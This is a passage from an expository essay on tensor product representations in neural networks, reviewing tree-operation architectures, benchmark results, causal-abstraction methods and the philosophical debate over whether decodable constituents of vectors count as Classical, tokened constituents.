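| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller | 43.0 | 80.5 | 52.0 |
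| TP-Transformer, much smaller | 30.0 | 79.0 | 54.7 |

The TP-Transformer set a record for the dataset, but its gain over an ordinary transformer was small. When the two networks were similar in size, the gain shrank to one point, and the ordinary transformer did slightly better beyond the training range. The smallest TP-Transformer is better evidence for role vectors, because it roughly matched the ordinary transformer with a third fewer parameters. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much larger gap on mixed arithmetic, 83 per cent against 61, but its TP-Transformer had trained for more than twice as many steps.

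Schlag and colleagues sorted the role vectors that one head had learned into 20 groups and found separate groups for digits in numerators and denominators. In a fraction of fractions such as (a/b)/(c/d), the head gave d the same kind of role as a. This is correct because simplifying the expression to (a × d)/(b × c) puts both in the numerator.

A related design, in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), builds each role from a limited dictionary of learned role vectors. According to Smolensky and colleagues, it learned to encode syntax mostly in the roles and meaning mostly in the fillers.

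### A network that edits trees

Smolensky and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in these designs, which is that the networks keep fillers and roles apart but nothing encourages them to process the two separately. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* with the Differentiable Tree Machine, which can change a structure only through three fixed operations from the programming language Lisp. The car operation extracts the left branch of a tree, cdr extracts the right branch, and cons joins two trees under a new root.

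The machine stores each tree as a TPR with one role for each position. A tree for "big dogs bark" could be:

T = S ⊗ r_root + NP ⊗ r₀ + big ⊗ r₀₀ + dogs ⊗ r₀₁ + bark ⊗ r₁

Here 0 means left and 1 means right, so r₀₁ is the role of the left branch's right child. Extracting the left branch should give:

car(T) = NP ⊗ r_root + big ⊗ r₀ + dogs ⊗ r₁

Extracting the subtree at position 0 removes the leading 0 from every role that starts with 0 and discards everything else. If the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, a single matrix does this for any tree. The matrix is the sum of r_x r₀ₓᵀ over all positions x, where r₀ₓᵀ picks out the filler at position 0x and r_x puts it at x. It acts only on the roles, so it works the same way for words the network has never seen.

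The network has to learn which operations to apply to which trees. It repeats these steps:

1. A transformer layer reads a compressed version of every tree in memory, which at first contains only the input.
2. It gives weights to the three operations, selects trees for them to work on, again by weights, and proposes a label for the new root.
3. A fixed component applies all three operations and adds up the results according to the weights.
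4. The network writes the resulting tree into memory.

*Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) reports that the experimenter sets the number of repetitions in advance, at 12 to 28. The last tree is the output. The weighted mixtures matter because training needs small changes in the weights to produce small changes in the output. When Soulos and colleagues forced the network to make all-or-nothing choices during training, accuracy fell below 10 per cent. By the end of normal training, the network had converged on one operation and one tree at each step, so they could read its behaviour as a program. It had also learned to insert new words such as "was". It made an empty tree by taking the right branch of a tree that had no right branch, then joined two empty trees under the new word.

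They compared it with four other networks on converting active sentences to logical formulas or back, and on extracting part of a tree. All five did well on examples like those in training. The test sets contained either adjectives that were absent from training or longer strings of adjectives, which put words in new positions:

| Network | Conversion, new words (%) | Conversion, new positions (%) | Extraction, new words (%) | Extraction, new positions (%) |
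|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable Tree Machine | 100 | 100 | 94 | 93 |
| Transformer | 0 | 0 | 66 | 68 |
| Recurrent network | 0 | 0 | 66 | 47 |
| Tree-shaped recurrent network | 0 | 10 | 66 | 74 |
| Transformer with tree positions | 0 | 3 | 66 | 64 |

The zeros for new words are weaker evidence against ordinary transformers than they seem. An ordinary transformer chooses each output word by a score it learns for that word, so it can't learn a useful score for a word missing from its training data. The four identical results of 66 per cent fit this explanation, since the right answer probably left out the new adjective in about two thirds of those examples. The Differentiable Tree Machine can move a word's vector to a new place without having learned anything about the word. A language model trained on much of the internet rarely has this problem because its training data contains nearly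 every word.

The results for new positions are better evidence for built-in structure. In another experiment, Soulos and colleagues let the network learn its own matrices instead of giving it car, cdr and cons. Accuracy stayed at 99 per cent for new words but dropped from 100 to 35 per cent for new positions. The network still had separate roles and fillers, but to handle new positions well it also needed operations that treat every position alike.

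### The sparse version

The original machine accepts only trees as input and output. It also needs a role for every possible position, and the number of positions doubles with each level of the tree. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, removed much of this burden by storing only the filled positions, each with a number. The root is 1, its left child is 2 and its right child is 3. The left child's children are 4 and 6. To extract the left branch, the network keeps the even positions and halves their numbers, so that 2, 4 and 6 become 1, 2 and 3. The resulting representation is still a TPR with certain constraints. This storage method and a better way of compressing trees for the transformer layer together reduced the network from 72 million parameters to about one million.

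The new version can also read plain sentences by treating each word as a one-node tree. This allowed tests on SCAN, the artificial commands that earlier work had used to study learned roles, and on GeoQuery, a set of about 500 real English questions to translate into database queries. A further task was to translate programs that use the variable z after training on programs with only x and y. The table gives the best of five runs:

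| Test | Transformer (%) | Sparse tree machine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, new variable | 3 | 61 |
| SCAN, word absent from training | 0 | 99 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 7 | 75 |
| SCAN, withheld pattern | 100 | 95 |
| SCAN, very different mix of combinations | 2 | 3 |
| GeoQuery, ordinary test | 88 | 73 |
| GeoQuery, withheld pattern | 79 | 20 |

The tree machine again did far better on new words. It succeeded on longer outputs only with output trees from a hand-written parser, and scored 6 per cent without them. Neither network could handle the SCAN test that puts familiar words in very different combinations, although a hybrid system that learns explicit grammar rules solved it completely. The transformer was clearly better on GeoQuery, which uses real English. The researchers suggest that GeoQuery has too few examples for its variety, but continuity was supposed to help symbolic computing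 cope with irregular input.

All the networks in these comparisons learned only from the task's training set. Soulos and colleagues excluded large pretrained models to compare designs without the effects of pretraining. Their results therefore can't show whether built-in trees would still help a model trained on trillions of words.

### A transformer programmed by hand

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) asked how a transformer could process symbols. They wrote a program and compiled it into a network's weights instead of training the network.

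The program follows a pattern from one example. If "john loves mary" becomes "mary hugs john", then "sue loves bill" should become "bill hugs sue". The words could equally be random letters, so knowledge of English is no help. Each token's vector stores several variables, such as the word, the part of the prompt it belongs to and the slot it fills. In the terms of a TPR, the variables are roles and their values are fillers. The program then works roughly as follows:

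1. "Loves" occurs in both inputs, so it is a fixed part of the pattern. "John" and "sue" fill the first slot, and "mary" and "bill" fill the second.
2. In the example's output, "mary" and "john" get the slots they had in its input. "Hugs" is new, so it is fixed. The output pattern is therefore second slot, "hugs", first slot.
3. To produce the first word of its answer, the network searches the new input for a word in the second slot. Only the key for "bill" matches the query, so attention copies "bill".
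4. The network continues through the pattern in the same way and produces "hugs" and "sue".

This program has 29 rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable", and each layer carries out one rule. The layer tests the condition by matching a query with a key, then uses the value vector to set the variable. Psychologists have long used such sets of rules, called production systems, to model human thought. Smolensky and colleagues proved that their programming language can express any computation that a computer can perform.

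The network got all of 1,000 examples right in each of four tests, including three harder ones with unfamiliar symbols, longer strings in each slot and more slots. A small transformer trained on about 280,000 examples was almost perfect on familiar material but scored 1 per cent with unfamiliar symbols, 69 per cent with longer strings and 22 per cent with more slots. It had seen the unfamiliar symbols in training, though only in exercises that required repeating them, so its failure with them is harder to attribute to lack of exposure than the failures in the tree experiments. GPT-4, the best of 12 commercial and open language models tested in late 2024, scored 75 per cent on the basic task.

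The perfect score confirms that the program is correct but provides no evidence about learning. Smolensky and colleagues state that they studied what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. The network also differs from a standard transformer in that each head attends to exactly one token, some groups of layers repeat until nothing changes, and each position passes its entire final state to the next. The program also requires that no word occur twice within an input or output.

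It is useful for studying trained networks mainly as a source of hypotheses. If a trained model used the same method, some head should attend to the tokens that a given rule selects, and tensor product decomposition should recover the variables from the model's vectors. Smolensky and colleagues think the binding identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found closely match their own labels for parts of the prompt. But a match with one variable does not show that a trained model runs the whole program.

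### How the forecast has fared

In 2022, Smolensky and colleagues called first-generation designs "insufficient for general higher cognition", such as reasoning and language. That judgment now looks wrong, because systems with no known TPR layers write long programs and prove new theorems. Open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 have no TPR layers, and the leading companies have not announced any in their closed models.

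Designs with built-in roles have meanwhile stayed small. The most recent, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026), introduces an attention mechanism that represents each object as a TPR with roles such as colour and shape. A head can search for an object whose colour is yellow, read off its shape and bind that shape to a new role. In one test, the network had to give one object a property of another, and the training data contained no red squares. A single layer made smaller errors on the missing combinations than a layer of ordinary attention or a standard residual network, even when two properties influenced each other. But the researchers supplied the roles and fillers by hand, so the network did not have to do the difficult work of finding them in an image. They also have not tested whether the advantage holds in a network with many layers.

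Nobody has shown that explicit roles would fail in a large model. The forecast that progress in language and reasoning would need them was wrong, but there is decent evidence that they help small networks generalise from limited data, at least on artificial tasks.

Proponents can reply that large models do have such structure and acquire it in training. Smolensky and colleagues suggested in 2024 that transformers succeed because they satisfy both principles, and the decompositions of language models by McCoy and colleagues offer some support. The 2022 paper had already cited the recurrent network that learned TPR-like vectors for SCAN. But if ordinary training produces the structure, there is much less reason to build it in, and the supposed second generation becomes mainly a way to save data or make networks easier to interpret.

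The reply also needs evidence that this structure is what makes the models generalise. A good TPR fit isn't enough, because a network can have regular vectors for familiar combinations and still fail on new ones. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) tests the connection more directly. It measures how well a transformer's internal vectors preserve the way inputs are composed, then adds a training penalty for failing to preserve it. The penalty improved generalisation to new combinations, although the network had no built-in roles.

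## When a decodable constituent counts as a tokened one

Editing a single role-filler pair in GPT-OSS usually changes the model's answers as if the sentence itself had changed. Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on whether a part that can be recovered from a vector is also present in it, which van Gelder's distinction left open. Fodor and McLaughlin's reply to Smolensky, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), makes the best-known case that it is not.

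### The argument from causes

Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. One expression is a Classical constituent of another only if a token of it occurs whenever a token of the other does.
2. Only something that has a token can cause anything.
3. When a network adds several role-filler pairs together in one vector, the vectors for the constituents need not occur anywhere in the result.
4. So those constituents cause nothing when the network processes the vector.
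5. To explain systematicity, a theory needs constituents that mental processes respond to. Vectors of this kind therefore can't explain it.

In the earlier example, the vector for "cat" does not appear anywhere in the matrix for "cat chases dog". Fodor and McLaughlin accepted that a vector for a whole sentence can represent the sentence's structure, but denied that it has that structure, just as a single code number can represent a three-word sentence without having three parts. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of Classical trees.

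They had another complaint, which doesn't depend on causes. They pointed out that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but he could equally well wire one so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. On the Classical picture, anyone who can think aRb must be able to think bRa, whereas connectionism allows either wiring.

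### Whether a language of thought needs separate parts

Fodor and McLaughlin present their definition of a constituent as a stipulation. Aydede argues in *Language of Thought* (1997) that it is the wrong definition even for a defender of the Classical view. Fodor and Pylyshyn had defined that view by two conditions, that representations are structured and that processes respond to their structure. Neither condition specifies how a physical token of a whole representation relates to tokens of its parts.

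Aydede makes the point with propositional logic, which needs an operation that takes two sentences and returns their conjunction. Different pairs must give different results, and the pair must be computable from the result. Writing "(A&B)" meets both conditions, but so would many notations in which no inscription of A appears. Logicians treat these as notations for the same formal system. Aydede concludes that a network that met both conditions without separate parts would still have a language of thought, though an unfamiliar one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also defends the language of thought against the supposed counterexamples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers, although it criticizes Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

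Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, keeps the stipulation but draws the opposite conclusion. Guarini counts the parts of a TPR as "components" and not constituents, and concludes that a network that uses TPRs doesn't implement a Classical machine. If the mind worked that way, there would be no language of thought, though there could still be mental representations that affect behaviour.

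Guarini and Aydede agree almost entirely about what such a network does but disagree about what to call it, and no experiment on a language model can settle that disagreement. Experiments can help answer whether a process can respond to a structure whose parts are not separately present, a question Aydede thought was still unsettled in 1997.

### Processing a structure without taking it apart

Changing the signs of the right-hand column in the matrix for "cat chases dog" turns [[1, 1], [1, −1]] into [[1, −1], [1, 1]], the matrix for "dog chases cat". This swaps subject and object without computing the vector for either noun. It works for any two nouns because the left column is the sum of the two noun vectors and the right column is the subject's vector minus the object's.

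Smolensky proved that one linear transformation can carry out a large class of such operations. In one example, the transformation turns the structure of "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush" into a logical formula in which Bush does the admiring. A scientist can describe the result with symbols, but no symbolic algorithm describes the steps that produce it. Smolensky regards this as the theory's main attraction.

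Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation that defends the Classical view, considers it a defect that a network can transform a tree without the tree's constituents occurring inside the network. To explain why one matrix turns the tree (x, y) into (y, x), we break the matrix down into steps that extract x and y and put them back in the other order. But these steps are part of our mathematical description. x and y need not occur in the network itself, and on Tetzlaff's view, constituents that never occur can't have effects.

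Smolensky compared the parts of a vector to the notes of a chord, which a listener can pick out even though the air carries a single complex wave. Tetzlaff replies that each note's wave is in the air and passes through the others unchanged, while a network can compute a sum whose parts never existed. This contrast is less clear for recorded music. A single loudspeaker cone can play a chord, so nothing produces the notes separately, yet listeners still hear them because different places in the inner ear respond to different frequencies. If the notes are present in that case, parts can be present without having occurred on their own. The notes differ from any other set of waves with the same sum because the ear responds to them separately.

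Constituent surgery tests whether a network responds to parts of a vector in a similar way. In GPT-OSS, changes calculated from one set of filler and role vectors worked across many sentences. Each edit replaces one whole vector with another, which could change the output even if the code gave each sentence an arbitrary vector. But under such a code, the change that moves "polite" from object to subject in one sentence would do nothing useful in the next. Tetzlaff takes from Fodor the criterion that a property is a cause if, by some law, its occurrence is enough to bring about a certain kind of event under suitable conditions. The results come reasonably close to such a law about role-filler pairs, although the pairs are properties of whole vectors and not separate objects.

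The argument from causes therefore seems to use "token" in two senses, but it needs a single sense that makes both its steps true. If a token has to be a separate pattern, the pairs have no tokens, but they appear to have effects, so it is false that only tokened things can be causes. That claim is true if having a token means being realised in a way that makes its own difference to behaviour, but in that sense the pairs in GPT-OSS have tokens.

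This may not help the connectionist case. Tetzlaff shows that if the constituents of a TPR were tokened whenever the whole is, one could write a grammar for them that specifies which products and sums are well formed. The matrices that process the vectors would also break down into steps of a Classical algorithm. The network would then be a Classical machine running in an unusual medium. So the better the edits work, the more they support Fodor and Pylyshyn's suspicion that successful networks would be implementations of Classical architectures.

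### From decodable to separate

Several possible standards lie between "someone could work out the constituent from the vector" and "the constituent is there as a separate piece". Three codes help to compare them: a cipher that scrambles a whole sentence as one block, so that changing a word changes the whole encoding; a lookup table that gives every sentence a random vector; and a TPR with linearly independent role vectors.

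| A part counts as present if | Encrypted sentence | Lookup table | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| some function can decode it | Yes, with the key | Yes, with the table | Yes |
| a linear function can decode it | No | No, if the table is large | Yes |
| a general rule can rebuild the whole from such parts | Yes, if the cipher counts as a rule | No | Yes |
| adding and subtracting parts changes behaviour as predicted | No | No | Depends on the network that reads it |
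| it is a separate piece of the whole | No | No | Only if each role has its own slot |

The size of the table matters because a linear probe can decode any labels if there are few enough sentences. Fifty random vectors of 100 numbers each are almost certainly linearly independent, so some linear function will fit whatever labels we give them.

The cipher meets van Gelder's definition of functional compositionality, because it provides a general, effective and reliable way to build the ciphertext from the words and to recover them from it. But a device that received the ciphertext without the key could not respond to the words. Functional compositionality is therefore too weak to explain systematicity unless the processes that use the code can also exploit its compositional structure.

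Requiring separate pieces has the opposite problem, because the requirement is irrelevant. A machine that wrote formulas on a tape but processed each one as a single, undivided picture would have separate parts without systematicity.

A better standard is whether editing the parts changes the model's behaviour, because the argument from systematicity is about what mental processes respond to. This standard excludes information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, as seemed mostly true of phrase boundaries in BERT. It isn't sufficient by itself, because edits could also add or remove primitive features, and only the tests with withheld pairs can rule that out. The standard also has to limit what counts as an edit.

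### What goes wrong with unrestricted mappings

Anyone with the key can edit an encrypted sentence by decrypting it, changing a word and encrypting it again. The edit always works, even though all the structure is in the procedure rather than the ciphertext. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a popular way of testing networks has the same weakness.

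The method comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends partly as a protection against "just-so" stories about how models work. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and test whether a network implements it:

1. They choose a reversible function, the alignment map, that turns a hidden vector into new coordinates, and assign some of the coordinates to each variable.
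2. They run the network on two inputs and replace one variable's coordinates in the first run with those from the second.
3. They reverse the map, put the new vector back into the network and let it finish.
4. They check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if its variable had changed in the same way.

Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that with arbitrary maps, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs lead to different hidden vectors and that each output can be produced by some hidden vector. These assumptions let the map recover the input from the hidden vector, run the algorithm itself and produce a new hidden vector that makes the network give the required answer.

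This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to reach 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights. The task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They also found matches in the smallest trained models of the Pythia family, which can't do the task.

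Linear maps avoid this result, but they rest on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and some networks, such as the small recurrent networks with onion representations, don't. Researchers therefore risk missing real structure if they allow only simple maps and finding structure that isn't there if they allow complex ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. They found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which suggests that the complexity of the map required is itself informative.

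The edits to GPT-OSS avoid this problem. McCoy and colleagues decided in advance that the edits would only add and subtract vectors, and they fitted those vectors to the model's representations rather than to its answers. But a failed edit would be only weak evidence that the structure is absent, because the model might hold it in a form that adding and subtracting vectors can't change.

### Many ways to divide a vector

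Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique parts, since it is the sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways. The matrix for "cat chases dog", for instance, can be written as either of these:

- cat ⊗ subject + dog ⊗ object
- (cat + dog) ⊗ subject + dog ⊗ (object − subject)

Guarini answers that sentences have the same problem, and that the right division into parts depends on the architecture. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents us from dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A Classical machine divides it at the spaces because someone built it to, and a TPR network can likewise have a mechanism that recovers fillers and roles.

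That is a fair reply on behalf of networks that someone designed to use TPRs. Nobody designed a language model to do so, and there is no blueprint to consult. Researchers have to find out which division the model respects, and the two above make different predictions. Suppose we want to replace "dog" with "fox". In the first version, we exchange dog ⊗ object for fox ⊗ object and get "cat chases fox". If we replace the last "dog" in the second version, we get:

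(cat + dog) ⊗ subject + fox ⊗ (object − subject) = (cat + dog − fox) ⊗ subject + fox ⊗ object

The object is now "fox", but the subject is a mixture that corresponds to no word. A network that uses the matrix as a TPR would handle the first edit and probably fail on the second. Requiring a division to predict unseen pairs rules out more candidates, because a division invented for one sentence doesn't help predict others.

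Even such tests don't determine the filler and role vectors uniquely. If we double every filler vector and halve every role vector, their products and all the predictions stay the same. The evidence can therefore support a claim about how "cat" and "subject" combine, but it can't identify one vector as the model's own vector for "cat".

It can't identify the binding operation either. Cognitive scientists have proposed several other ways to bind vectors, known together as vector symbolic architectures. One of them, holographic reduced representations, combines two vectors into one of the same length. With the filler (2, 1) and the role (3, 5), the tensor product is [[6, 10], [3, 5]]. The holographic code adds the entries on each diagonal, which gives (6 + 5, 10 + 3) = (11, 13). A linear transformation of the tensor product can do this addition, so a TPR with such a transformation fits a holographic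 code perfectly.

The same is true of the other major codes in this family. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they hypothesize only that networks bind by multiplication and combine the results by addition. But the difference matters for the standards in the table. A full TPR with independent roles allows exact unbinding, whereas a compressed code usually returns the filler with noise from the other pairs, and the network then has to find the closest known word. Two networks with equally good fits may therefore differ in how cleanly their parts can be separated.

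### Separate words, scattered roles

Fodor and McLaughlin wrote about networks that put a whole structure into one vector. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so the words count as separate pieces by the strictest standard in the table. In this respect a prompt is concatenative, like a formula on a tape.

A word's vector most resembles a Classical token at the input, where the word starts with the same vector in every sentence. In later layers, the vector also contains information about other words. The Classical explanation of systematicity, as Tetzlaff sets it out, requires a constituent to contribute the same content in every context. A vector for "tourists" that also encodes that the tourists are polite is not a pure token of "tourists", although the part that encodes the word itself might be.

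The arrangement of the words is less like a formula. The order of the marks on a tape determines who loves whom, whereas GPT-OSS spreads information about roles over the vectors of several tokens. A binding identifier is more local and meets the standard of predictable edits, but it fails the standard of separateness because it shares a vector with the word.

It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a transformer as a whole has tokened constituents in the strict sense. Words are tokened in this sense, at least near the input, but roles are not, and neither are the words of a sentence that the model has stored in the vector of a full stop. If separate tokens were enough, even an untrained transformer would have Classical constituents, because its architecture provides one vector per token.

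### Regular vectors without general competence

Although the argument from causes fails, the complaint about *The Last of the Mohicans* still stands. Guarini replies that "connectionist architecture" is too vague a target. In an architecture that represents everything with TPRs, anything that can represent aRb can also represent bRa, because multiplication and addition work the same way whichever filler goes with which role. But this guarantee comes from the design. An ordinary transformer can produce vectors that fit a TPR without any component that multiplies fillers by roles, and then nothing guarantees that its vectors for a new combination will also fit one.

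The word2vec thought experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe is an extreme case, because exposure to the right examples produces both the regularity and the competence, and the regularity doesn't produce the competence. Word2vec is a lookup table, whereas a transformer computes the vector for a new sentence with the same weights it uses for familiar ones, so what it learns from one word can affect how it processes another. The thought experiment shows only that regular vectors don't guarantee generalisation. To find out what happens in a real model, one would have to withhold certain pairs from the model's own training, as well as from the fitting, and test whether its vectors for those pairs still follow the TPR equation and whether it understands sentences containing them.

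Defenders of the Classical view want more than good performance on such a test. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the claim that thought is systematic against critics who had denied it, and maintains that any rival to the language of thought must explain this systematicity. Tetzlaff presents systematicity as a law with exceptions only in unusual circumstances such as brain damage. A language model might satisfy such a law because the people who wrote its training text can think both aRb and bRa. Human systematicity would then explain the model's, but would still need an explanation itself. McCoy and colleagues similarly concede that symbolic structure in networks may depend on training data from symbolic systems, and that language models need far more text than children do.

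The Classical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. A programmer could write a Classical grammar that lists "John" as a possible subject but not as a possible object, and the machine would run it. To exclude such grammars, the Classical theorist has to add that minds have rules for noun phrases in general. Constituents make those general rules easy to state, but they don't explain why a mind has them instead of narrower ones.

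### Three views of symbols in networks

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on how symbols relate to neural networks. According to eliminativism, the success of networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind, except perhaps as rough descriptions. Implementationalism is Fodor and Pylyshyn's position that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, is the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice only approximate them.

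The edits are hard to reconcile with strong eliminativism. If role-filler pairs were only a loose summary of a model's behaviour, we would have no reason to expect that adding a pair to its vectors would change an answer in the right way. A more modest eliminativist could accept the pairs but deny that they explain much beyond the simple tasks in which researchers have found them.

Choosing between the other two positions requires a clear definition of implementation. Under Guarini's strict definition, a lower-level system implements a higher-level account only if that account is a complete and precise algorithm for the system's behaviour. A program in Pascal meets this standard because it determines what the machine code has to do. Higher-level accounts of Smolensky's networks don't, because only the equations for individual units describe the networks' behaviour completely.

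Fodor and McLaughlin replied that lower levels are always more precise, and that chemistry is still legitimate even if it can't be reduced to quantum mechanics. Guarini answers that the imprecision here has nothing to do with faulty hardware. This point applies well to language models, since a chip can carry out every multiplication in GPT-OSS as specified and the model may still depart from the symbolic description. The departure then comes from the network, not the chip.

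McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, partly because their edits to GPT-OSS worked only about 90 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because some edits to a symbol system would also fail if the researchers had slightly wrong roles or imprecise vectors, and both are likely when people choose the roles by hand. Their other main evidence, that a reader did better with fitted full-stop vectors than with real ones, may reflect averaging. The models' own mistakes are stronger evidence. When a model removes a pill from one box but doesn't add it to another, it departs from the symbolic account, and errors in the researchers' fitting can't explain that. An implementationalist could still respond that the model is running a different and worse symbolic program.

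Limitivists also need to specify which limit they mean. McCoy and colleagues leave this open, mentioning unlimited training, network size and numerical precision, among others. Unless limitivists specify one, almost any accuracy between chance and perfection fits the theory. If the limit is size or training, the theory makes a testable prediction that symbolic descriptions should become more exact as models grow or learn. There are some signs of this, since exchanging identifiers worked better in larger models and Sutter and colleagues could use simpler maps later in training, but neither result shows that the errors would shrink to zero.

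Departures from strict symbols might not shrink if they are useful. McCoy and colleagues suggest that they could help a network combine general rules with the fuzzy, statistical side of language. If so, further training might preserve them, and a better model would not necessarily be more symbolic.
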